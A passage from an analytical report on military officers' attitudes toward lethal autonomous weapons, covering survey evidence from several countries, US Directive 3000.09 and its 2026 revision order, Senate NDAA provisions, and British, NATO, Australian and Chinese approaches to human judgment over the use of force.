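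The survey also asked trainees which risks influenced their answers. More than 86 percent rated the accuracy of targeting as important, and 83 percent rated safety as important. Loss of human control came next at 75.5 percent, well ahead of accountability at 59.4 percent. The risk that trainees most often called unimportant was a clash with the values of the armed forces. Galliott and Wyatt infer that more trainees feared a machine going out of control than worried about who would be held accountable for it.

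Between 83 and 89 percent of respondents considered it important that autonomous systems might reduce harm to Australian troops, allies and civilians. Fewer than 12 percent said the same about harm to enemy combatants. Few of them would have supported Sparrow's argument about respect for enemy soldiers.

Willingness to deploy beside a robot partly reflects concern for personal safety. A cadet might refuse to stand near an armed machine but still be happy to launch one from twenty miles away. Most of the respondents were also students with little experience of command. Their answers could still matter to the armed forces because, as Galliott and Wyatt point out, a platoon that distrusts a machine is likely to ignore it or leave it behind, regardless of doctrine.

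### British, Finnish and Dutch evidence

In a study published in 2025, Miron and colleagues surveyed senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College. According to Lushenko, these officers drew on much the same considerations as the Americans when they judged AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. That suggests the pattern is not unique to American officers, although the similarity is not very surprising because British and American officers train and fight together so often.

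A Finnish study is a better test of how attitudes change, because the researchers asked similar officers the same questions twice. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on the General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. Across both surveys, 134 officers replied, 69 percent of those invited, and most had served ten to fifteen years. The researchers told respondents to assume that the law allowed each proposal and that other NATO members had already approved something similar.

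Respondents considered the statement that advanced AI could independently manage precisely defined and limited operations, including giving orders to soldiers. Many replied that people must make the decisions that affect human lives and take responsibility for lethal force. Some thought an AI might give orders to autonomous systems but not to humans. Others saw no harm in a machine giving an order when there was practically no alternative, because a person would have given the same order.

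Another statement proposed limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Several officers called this a deliberate weakening of their own forces. By autumn 2025, most answers favored using AI as widely as possible, and officers argued that limits would give the adversary an advantage. This is the clearest sign in any of these surveys that military opinion changed over time, and the change was toward wider use. However, the statement covered every possible use of AI in war, so an officer could reject the limit and still insist that a person approve each strike.

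Turunen and Keinonen conclude that the officers strongly support AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stays on the loop. Taken literally, that phrase would permit operator-supervised weapons. Many of the officers wanted a stricter limit and wrote that humans should always have the last word. Turunen and Keinonen remark that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority."

A Dutch study by Verdiesen (2017) appears to find the opposite. Lushenko cites it among research that portrays service members as deferring uncritically to machines, and objects that such work often relies on qualitative methods whose claims can't be disproved. The two findings may not conflict, because someone can express doubts about a machine in a questionnaire and still accept its recommendations at work. For this reason, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested West Point cadets for automation bias in *What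 is Human in Judgment* (2026) instead of asking them about it.

### Soldiers who depend on the weapon

Macdonald and Schneider surveyed American controllers and observers who call in air support, and reported in 2019 that they preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed this, according to the Modern War Institute. A remote pilot flies the drone and decides when to shoot, so a moral objection to letting machines make lethal decisions cannot explain the preference. Some of the distrust recorded as resistance to autonomy in other surveys may likewise be a wish for somebody who shares the danger, or for equipment that has worked before.

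US Army weapons engineers asked soldiers more directly about lethal autonomous weapons. For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected answers between December 2023 and September 2024, partly online and partly from soldiers who had just taken part in field exercises. Their sample was international but mostly American. Eighty-eight people answered open questions about what such weapons should be able to do.

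Some officers said they would never use an autonomous weapon. Others would accept one if a person supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and a few were content to let AI identify, target and engage by itself. The group generally encouraged the development of these weapons. Their concerns about reliability included battery life, bad weather and lost connections, which soldiers worry about with any equipment. They also wanted an emergency stop, an explanation of how the system told friend from foe, and its record on similar missions.

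Respondents wanted at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 percent for friendly troops and civilians. A separate group of 22 said how confident an AI would have to be before they would act on its judgment, and the average answer was between 70 and 80 percent. Accuracy and confidence are different measures, but if the AI were well calibrated, a soldier who acted on judgments with a stated confidence of 70 percent would be wrong three times in ten. Mezzacappa and colleagues warn against relying on figures from so few people, and admit that their questions did not distinguish clearly enough between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

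### Officers compared with civilians

If officers object to autonomous weapons because of their profession, their answers should differ from those of civilians. The broadest civilian survey is *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch. For this survey, the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

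Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defense system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Respondents supported non-lethal uses more than lethal ones, and support dropped most sharply when no person oversaw a lethal system.

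The officers at the war colleges rated trust and the civilians rated appropriateness, but both groups preferred non-lethal uses and human oversight, and neither rejected military AI outright. Officers may therefore share the preference for a human decision with most people, and their training may reinforce it. The preference would then be more widespread than a professional norm, but officers would have less reason to defend it as their own.

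Officers may differ from the public in how they respond to regulation. Lushenko notes that earlier research found no effect of regulation on public support for military AI, whereas it clearly affected the officers' trust. Officers have more reason to care about the rules because their own careers and liberty depend on them.

Jungherr and colleagues also separated moral objections from other attitudes, which none of the studies of officers did. They asked whether respondents agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Agreement was almost unrelated to people's overall view of military AI. It predicted lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support about four times as strongly.

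Older polls of civilians suggest how much the wording matters. Galliott and Wyatt describe a 2016 study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48 to 27 percent when the question said the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. A 2019 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, mentioned no such benefits and found that 59 percent of Australians were opposed.

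### From a questionnaire to a war

All of this evidence comes from people judging hypothetical weapons. The war college officers had time to read and reflect, and Lushenko acknowledges that the survey could not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. Randomly combining features also produced some unrealistic cases, such as communications equipment that caused civilian casualties. Officers may have given the answers they thought their profession expected, although a conjoint design reduces this risk by hiding which feature the researcher cares about.

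The samples limit how widely the findings apply. Officers at a war college are more senior than most of the people who will operate autonomous weapons, and Lushenko's respondents are not a representative sample of the US military, or even of the Army and Navy. None of these researchers set out to survey officers in Russia, China, Israel or Ukraine, where opinions about such weapons may matter more now than in Finland or Australia.

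Much of the American and Australian data is also old for this subject. The Australian cadets answered in 2019, and the war college officers in October 2023. By the time of the civilian survey, autonomous drones had become an important part of the war in Ukraine, and Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that American forces used AI to select targets in their 2026 air strikes on Iran. Officers who have since used these tools may trust them more, or may have seen them fail. Only the Finnish researchers questioned comparable officers before and after 2024.

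None of the surveys recorded what officers did. An officer who distrusts a weapon may refuse it, use it cautiously, or approve it because everyone else has. Lushenko's second experiment suggests that the last response is common enough to take seriously. High trust is no better at predicting what an officer will do, since an officer could trust a weapon completely and still be forbidden to use it.

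### A moral objection or a demand for reliability

Officers and soldiers in these surveys talk mostly about reliability. They want accurate systems that spare civilians and their own side, stop on command, and have a record that commanders can inspect. Precision raised the war college officers' trust by slightly more than full autonomy lowered it. If the two effects add, officers would trust a very precise, fully autonomous system about as much as a moderately precise one under shared control.

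Concerns about reliability only partly explain officers' distrust of autonomous systems. In the conjoint experiment, each case stated the system's precision, civilian casualties and contribution to the mission separately from its autonomy. When these were the same, officers still trusted a fully autonomous system less, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. They may have doubted the stated figures or feared failures that an average would hide. But some probably disliked the absence of a person for its own sake, and a few wrote that they did.

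This remainder is hard to interpret because the survey question asked about trust, which Lushenko defines as an expectation about performance and explicitly not about rightful conduct. An officer who thought it wrong to let a machine kill, but was sure the machine would work, could honestly have given it a 5. Lushenko's results could therefore understate moral objections, and they cannot show how many officers hold them. Putting the three moral statements from the civilian survey to a large sample of officers would help show how many do.

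On current evidence, a minority of officers and soldiers reject lethal autonomy on principle. More want a person involved to preserve control and accountability, and would accept less human involvement as systems improve. Even firm objectors may not resist for long. One officer at the war colleges wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI would be a big part of the future and that this had to be considered too.

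## What does US Directive 3000.09 require, and how has it changed?

Officers in the surveys wanted weapons that work reliably and stop on command, and they wanted someone to be accountable for what the weapons do. Directive 3000.09 turns much of this into procedure by requiring the services to design and test weapons in certain ways and naming the senior officials who must approve many autonomous ones. It does not require a person to choose each target, although Pentagon officials have described it as if it did.

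The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, from design to use in combat. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The central rule requires the services to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The glossary defines terms such as "failure," "operator" and "state transition matrix," but not this phrase. The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2016 statement, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the appropriate level varies with the environment in which a weapon operates, according to Just Security. A ship's crew facing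 a salvo of missiles has seconds to react, while a team tracking one person through a city may have days.

The rule concerns what a weapon's design allows and does not specify when people exercise their judgment. Officials who review a new weapon must consider human judgment in its "envisioned planning and employment processes." A commander could therefore exercise that judgment before launch by setting the search area, the time limit and the category of target, as Deveraux proposed.

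People who order the use of these weapons or fire them must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the standing orders on when troops may use force. The military services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment.

### Testing

Before a weapon enters service, engineers must check that its hardware and software meet their specifications and suit their purpose. Testers must then try the weapon under realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts to it, and look for unexpected behavior. The results must give the department "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must break off the attack or get further input from an operator.

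Weapons that use AI must undergo extra tests to show that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. After initial operational testing, any further change to the weapon, including new software, triggers more checks.

The directive also requires controls that let trained operators see which actions are theirs and which the machine will perform, check the machine's status, and switch its functions on and off. The system's technology and data sources must be transparent, auditable and explainable to the relevant personnel. In principle, this protects officers from having to sign off on a strike without knowing why the software picked one truck over another. It is unclear how far engineers can meet this requirement for software trained on millions of images.

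The directive's requirements allow for some error. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as cutting unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." The directive gives no number for what is acceptable, so the department must decide. The soldiers who told Mezzacappa and colleagues that they wanted at least 90 percent accuracy were asking for a more specific standard than the directive sets.

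### The senior review

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, twice.

The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval before formal development begins. For the largest programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, a set point in the acquisition process. For others, it begins after a preliminary design review, once engineers have reduced the main technical risks. Engineers can therefore do a good deal of research and early prototyping before seeking this approval.

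The second approval comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research under secretary as an approver. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, however it was purchased. Sending a prototype to a war counts as fielding, but using a weapon in an exercise or experiment does not.

At the first review, officials largely judge the weapon's design and plans. They verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that test plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the second review, demonstrations must have shown that commanders and operators can exercise their judgment with the weapon. A system must also be in place to detect changes in the environment or data that could cause failures, and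 lawyers must have finished their review.

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises the reviewers. Its members come from the under secretaries' offices, the department's lawyers, its AI and testing offices, and the Joint Staff. Services can also ask the group whether a weapon needs senior review.

The vice chairman, whose post Selva held when he testified in 2017, is the only military officer among the reviewers. All three reviewers must approve, so the profession has a veto at each stage. But in urgent military need, the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. As the directive is worded, an under secretary could do this even if the vice chairman opposed the weapon. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the human-judgment standard and the testing rules would still apply. The directive does not define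 urgent military need or set an expiry date for a waiver.

### An interceptor on the flowchart

The 2023 version includes a flowchart of yes-or-no questions for determining whether a weapon needs senior review. For example, if the Army developed a truck-mounted launcher that fires small interceptor drones at incoming attack drones, and the answer to any of the exemption questions was yes, the launcher would go through the ordinary purchasing process without senior review.

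One question is whether officials have already approved a substantially similar weapon, or whether the Army intends to use the launcher only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The launcher is semi-autonomous if a soldier picks each incoming drone and the launcher then hits it. But a soldier can't pick targets fast enough when forty drones arrive together, so the Army adds a mode in which the software chooses them. With that mode, the launcher counts as autonomous, even if its crew uses the mode only in an emergency.

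The Army can still avoid the review if the launcher defends a base with people on it, or a crewed vehicle or ship, against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. An operator must supervise the launcher, and it may target only materiel, meaning equipment. A launcher that guards a base while a soldier watches the screen, ready to stop it, meets these conditions. Similar exemptions cover supervised systems that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The last exemption could cover a version that jammed the drones' radios without striking them.

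If the Army then decided to send the interceptors after the enemy's drone-launching trucks twenty miles away, that would no longer be local defense, and no exemption would apply. The launcher would need the senior review before formal development and again before fielding. It would also need the review if it defended only the base but ran without human supervision, or if the Army wanted the software to select enemy soldiers as targets.

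Under the flowchart, the Army goes ahead if the reviewers approve the new use, and does not develop or field the system if they refuse. The chart does not rule out any category of weapon in advance.

A weapon that skips the senior review still has to meet the human-judgment standard and pass testing and legal review. Officials must also document why it is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. The exemptions fit existing practice, since crews have long relied on supervised defenses such as Patriot to stop incoming missiles. They also fit the cases officers object to least, in which a machine destroys other machines to protect a crew. None of the exemptions applies to an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets for lethal force, which is as close as the directive comes to treating the killing of people as a special case.

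### What officials say the directive requires

The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, and the words "in the loop" do not appear in it. It includes a process for fielding weapons that choose their own targets. In June 2026, however, a Defense Department official told a reporter that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities," according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

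The official may have meant something looser. A person always activates the weapon, and the official added that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for its lawful use. The directive supports that much. But most people who hear that a human is in the loop will picture someone approving each strike. Senator Peters and General Selva gave the same impression in their exchange nine years earlier.

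The directive requires developmental and operational tests of AI in weapons, but leaves the detailed methods to guidance from the department's chief AI officer and others. NOTUS's report that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI is therefore only partly right.

Just Security's more careful reading is that the military does not currently authorize the deployment of any offensive fully autonomous weapon. The directive's text supports a narrower claim, that nobody may field one without senior approval or a waiver. It is hard to establish whether the reviewers have ever approved one. Just Security found no reports of such a deployment, but no official denial either. In 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the reviews of particular weapons a reporter asked about, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*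 (2023).

This secrecy makes it hard to judge how well the review works as a brake. The three officials may have rejected several weapons or approved everything they saw. A service may also have dropped a proposal because its staff expected a refusal, an effect of the directive that would leave little public trace.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Deputy Secretary Carter's original directive, dated November 21, 2012, was partly an effort to prevent accidents. It set guidelines to reduce failures that could lead a weapon to attack the wrong target, and listed causes such as human error, software mistakes and enemy cyberattacks, as the Federation of American Scientists reported that month. It defined autonomous weapons much as the current version does. Carter's definition referred to a "human operator" and the 2023 definition refers only to an "operator," but the 2023 glossary defines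 an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

The 2023 version also kept the duty of commanders and operators to use these weapons carefully and lawfully, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The human-judgment standard also predates the 2023 version, since American diplomats were already explaining it in 2016.

Most of what Deputy Secretary Hicks added in 2023 concerns procedure. The flowchart and the working group help program managers learn whether a weapon needs review and what the reviewers will ask. Hicks also tied the directive to the ethical principles for AI that the secretary of defense had adopted in February 2020, which require the military's use of AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" comes closest to what the soldiers in the surveys asked for, since it means people can disengage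 or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

The AI principles apply only to weapons that use AI, and not all autonomous weapons do, but an official told Garamone that AI was likely to play a growing role. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whose 2016 polling tested how wording changes opposition to autonomous weapons, later joined the Pentagon and worked on the 2023 update. He told NOTUS that the drafters wanted the directive to adapt to new technologies.

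Neither version reserves the choice of targets for humans. The second, issued ten years after the first, set out a clearer process and a broader set of tests but did not tighten the rule on who decides to kill.

### Trump's order for a new version

President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, so its 90-day deadline for updating the directive fell on September 3. The memorandum also orders annual reviews, which put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Before that, more than a decade had passed between major versions. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave a reason for more frequent updates, telling NOTUS that new technology could make any AI policy outdated within six months.

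The White House memorandum requires the new version to fit four policy aims. The first is adoption, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." The second is adapting commercial and open-source AI for national security. The third, assurance, requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the government to ensure that no company can disable a system troops depend on. The fourth, accountability, covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Commanders remain responsible for meeting those obligations, but the passage does not mention decisions to use force.

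The aims that the update must serve therefore do not include human judgment over the use of force. In the memorandum, Trump did criticize rival countries for using autonomous technology with little regard for "appropriate human oversight," and he ordered the update to respect the chain of command. The requirement that AI be controllable also suggests some human role, but the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed," which a supervisor could do without approving any of an autonomous weapon's targets. The drafters could plausibly comply whether they kept the human-judgment standard or dropped it.

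Outside experts suggested changes for the update. Just Security called for clearer limits on how loosely an operator may define a group of targets, and for clarity about AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. CSIS went further and argued that the department should treat the AI-driven kill chain itself as a weapon system. That could bring the software that proposes targets under the directive, which currently excludes systems that are not weapons.

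Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the speed. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and less rigorous reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The letter had six questions, with answers due by June 26:

1. How will the update prevent friendly fire, including attacks that result from an AI system's targeting recommendations?
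2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights in allied countries?
3. How is it balancing fast adoption against the risk that adversaries will manipulate these weapons into causing such incidents?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
5. Does the department brief allies when it fields autonomous weapons in their territory or moves them through it?
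6. Who works on reducing civilian harm from these systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on them, have dedicated staff for this?

In the letter's opening, Gallego asked about safeguards under any revision that would curtail human judgment. The questions that follow concern practical harm to troops, civilians and alliances, and none is about whether a person should approve each strike. He was blunter with NOTUS, arguing that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. About a week after sending the letter, he had received no reply.

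As of December 6, 2026, three months after the deadline, no updated directive appeared to be public. The department may have finished one without releasing it. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the new policy on military AI could stay secret even if the directive is published. The 2023 version is the latest one that outsiders can read. The department has set firmer dates for its planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

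### The Senate's attempt to make it law

Congress could write the standard into law, which would stop the Pentagon from changing it on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy. The committee approved the draft in June 2026 by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

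The section on autonomy mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. It also includes parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, whose own bill was the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly wanted people to retain authority over the lethal use of force. Arms Control Today has the fullest account of the resulting section, which the table compares with the directive.

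| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same standard, plus "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" |
| Supervision | A condition of some exemptions from senior review | Weapons must allow supervision, intervention and a return to manual control |
| Senior review | Before formal development and before fielding | The same process, written into statute |
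| Records | Data collection and monitoring after fielding | Records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a repository of failures and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | No use of AI or autonomy to decide on a launch or detonation |
| Who can change it | The department's leaders | Congress |

The row on supervision could matter most. The directive permits an autonomous weapon that nobody can watch or stop after launch, if reviewers approve it. A munition hunting tanks where radio signals are jammed would have trouble meeting the Senate's requirements if officials read them literally. The department's lawyers might argue that an automatic cutoff or a preset time limit is a sufficient means of termination, and the final wording could decide whether that argument holds.

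The draft also forbids lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment," according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). NOTUS pointed out that the draft does not explain how much judgment is appropriate. Congress would make the standard harder to remove but let the Pentagon largely decide what it means.

The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Another provision, from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study whether reliance on AI erodes essential military skills, which bears on officers' claim to expertise. The bill's enforcement looks weaker than its text. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as intended, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, Arms Control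 Today reported.

The House bill would instruct the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, but it is less detailed and defers more to the department. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In the previous year's act, Congress similarly told senior Pentagon officials to form a steering committee and write policy on advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

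Democrats then blocked the Senate bill on July 14 for a reason unrelated to autonomous weapons. They were protesting the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The vote to begin debate was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, and senators moved to take the bill up again on July 27, as LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records.

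The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cited it by its Senate bill number. In early December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed no text that both chambers had agreed on. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, described the bill as almost done. The House and Senate have to reconcile their versions before the bill goes to the president, and they could drop the stricter language on autonomy when they do.

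### A norm or a policy?

Formally, Directive 3000.09 is a civilian policy. Deputy secretaries issued both versions, civilians cast two of the three votes in each review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review altogether. Officers advise on the text and can veto individual weapons, but they cannot stop a rewrite.

The directive's content owes more to the military profession. Its rules on testing, training and predictable effects address the objection about control, which was also the most common concern in the surveys. The duties of commanders and the requirement for explainable technology partly address the objection about responsibility. The belief that a person should make the choice to kill had much less influence, as shown by the directive's flowchart, which includes a path for approving weapons that make that choice themselves.

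Officials keep describing a stricter rule than the written one, and this may be the better evidence that a norm exists. Selva in 2017 and the unnamed official in 2026 both spoke as though a human operator obviously had to be involved. They may have been describing what the military actually does, in which case practice is more restrictive than policy, or they may have been saying what a worried senator or reporter wanted to hear.

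Administrations of both parties have kept the human-judgment standard since 2012, but this is weaker evidence of commitment to it than it seems. The rule permits whatever level of judgment officials find appropriate, so nobody has had much reason to repeal it. Horowitz is relaxed about the coming update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable if the concern is losing control of the weapons, but it does little to address the concern that a reliable machine would choose whom to kill. Horowitz himself wants Congress to write the requirement for a human decision into law.

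The directive also sets only a minimum. It does not require a service to buy an autonomous weapon or a commander to use one, and officers can still insist that a person pick every target. If a new version dropped the human-judgment standard and the services carried on as before, the restraint would clearly be their own. Officers' habits have mostly matched the written rule so far, which makes it hard to know how much restraint would remain without it.

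## Do other armed forces hold the same norm?

The habit of keeping people involved in decisions to kill may come from the military profession or from American policy. If it comes from the profession, it should also appear in armed forces with few ties to the United States, rather than mainly among allies who train with American forces and use their equipment. Britain, NATO and Australia are therefore weak tests of where the habit comes from. China and Russia are better ones, though they publish much less.

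| Who | Wording on the human role | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Department directive, which its leaders can change |
| Britain | "Meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Ministry policy, compulsory for its staff, which the ministry can change |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care," with clear human responsibility | Principles that the allies agreed on, not law |
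| Australia | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | Department policy, with no published standard for the commander approving a strike |

### Britain's looser rule

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but allows people to provide it either by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. Setting limits would arguably be enough for a munition that hunts tanks inside a mapped area with no link to its crew, a weapon the Pentagon would class as autonomous. The ministry argues that constant supervision could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint," and gives the example of a ship defending itself against hypersonic weapons.

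The ministry also declared that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and no intention of developing them. Christian Enemark told Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that the government had defined autonomous systems more strictly than the Red Cross, requiring them to understand higher-level intent and decide their own course of action. That definition seems to cover only sophisticated AI that may emerge in the future, so many weapons that the Pentagon calls autonomous would probably fall outside the British pledge. The campaign group Article 36 complained in *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* that context-appropriate involvement "could mean almost anything."

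The UK Ministry of Defence turned this policy into instructions for its staff in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Its standard is "meaningful human control," the phrase campaigners use in treaty talks, but the ministry means control exercised through the same context-appropriate involvement. The publication uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the risk, and the ministry calls the whole publication an "aiming point or ideal end state."

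Each use of AI is rated by the ethical risk that remains after safeguards. Uses with the two highest ratings go for approval to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers, and those with the next highest go to a central committee. The rules give AI in weapons special attention, but their wording would apparently let a service approve its own weapon if the remaining risk was rated moderate. No single officer has a veto like the one the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs holds under Directive 3000.09. The ministry also accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by an AI system, and relies on testing of the system's overall performance, which offers little to an officer who wants to account for a particular strike.

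Each part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Seventeen bodies, from the army to the ministry's own police, had done so by October 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers set up procedures, oversee training and submit a yearly statement on how their organization complies. They do not certify AI systems or take direct responsibility for using them in operations. The ministry describes the job as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical," which makes it closer to managing compliance than to upholding a norm about killing.

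### Pressure to loosen it

Some British officials want to make human involvement in lethal strikes optional, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026). Al Carns, the armed forces minister and a former Marine, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop and promised to stick to the existing rules, but indicated that machines might make targeting decisions in exceptional circumstances. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop," according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

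Like Selva in 2017, Carns described a stricter rule than the written one. The 2022 policy already lets people exercise control by setting limits in advance, so officials who want to drop a requirement for humans to choose every target are partly arguing against a requirement the policy doesn't contain. Officials in two countries have made the same mistake, which suggests that they share an expectation that goes beyond their policies.

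The policy had not visibly changed by autumn. In October, a written answer in the UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026) repeated that Britain promotes "safe, legal and ethical" use of military AI. But Britain also plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030 (Cole and Wilkinson, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, 2026).

Doubts about restraint also come from inside the profession. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank, draws on interviews with British policymakers, practitioners and industry experts. Several practitioners questioned the need for rigorous legal and ethical safeguards because the enemy does not feel bound by them, according to the UK Defence Journal. The team building the Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect sensors, commanders and weapons,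 adopted the principle that law and ethics "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it." The RUSI researchers objected that safeguards add steps and so take time. The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) gives suppliers the instruction "Assume automation; prove trust."

Other British practitioners are more cautious. *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), which draws on interviews with them and with legal experts, identifies legal accountability as one of the main difficulties of using AI in battlefield command.

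### NATO and Australia

NATO's members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. The Cove quotes the wording on responsibility, which calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care," a phrase that also appears in the Pentagon's AI principles of February 2020. The match looks more like American policy spreading through an alliance than like officers in each country reaching the same conclusion. NATO's phrase lacks the word "human" before "judgment," and an ally could probably comply by naming an officer to answer for a weapon that selects its own targets. The principles are a political commitment, and NATO has no court to enforce them.

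Australia adopted a defense AI policy in March 2026, but its published targeting doctrine does not yet explain how a commander should handle a target proposed by AI. An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to approve a target that an ally's software has proposed with 94 percent confidence. The commander has to ask over the radio, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" In practice, according to the article, Australians deployed with allies work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. An Australian officer's rule on human judgment may therefore come from the ally's software rather than from the Australian military profession.

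### What Chinese officers write

China has no known public equivalent of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so specialists study what its officers and military researchers write. In its 2011 dictionary of military terms, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. The definition, which the American PLA specialist Elsa Kania has highlighted, does not mention an operator's approval. It suggests that Chinese officers were thinking about autonomous attack before the Pentagon first issued its directive, though a dictionary entry does not authorize anyone to use such a weapon.

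In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Kania described Chinese military thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. Others have argued, in commentaries for *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, that people should make the plans and AI should carry them out, because machines lack a commander's creativity and cannot take responsibility. This is close to Selva's position, although a person could make the plan and still let a weapon choose individual targets.

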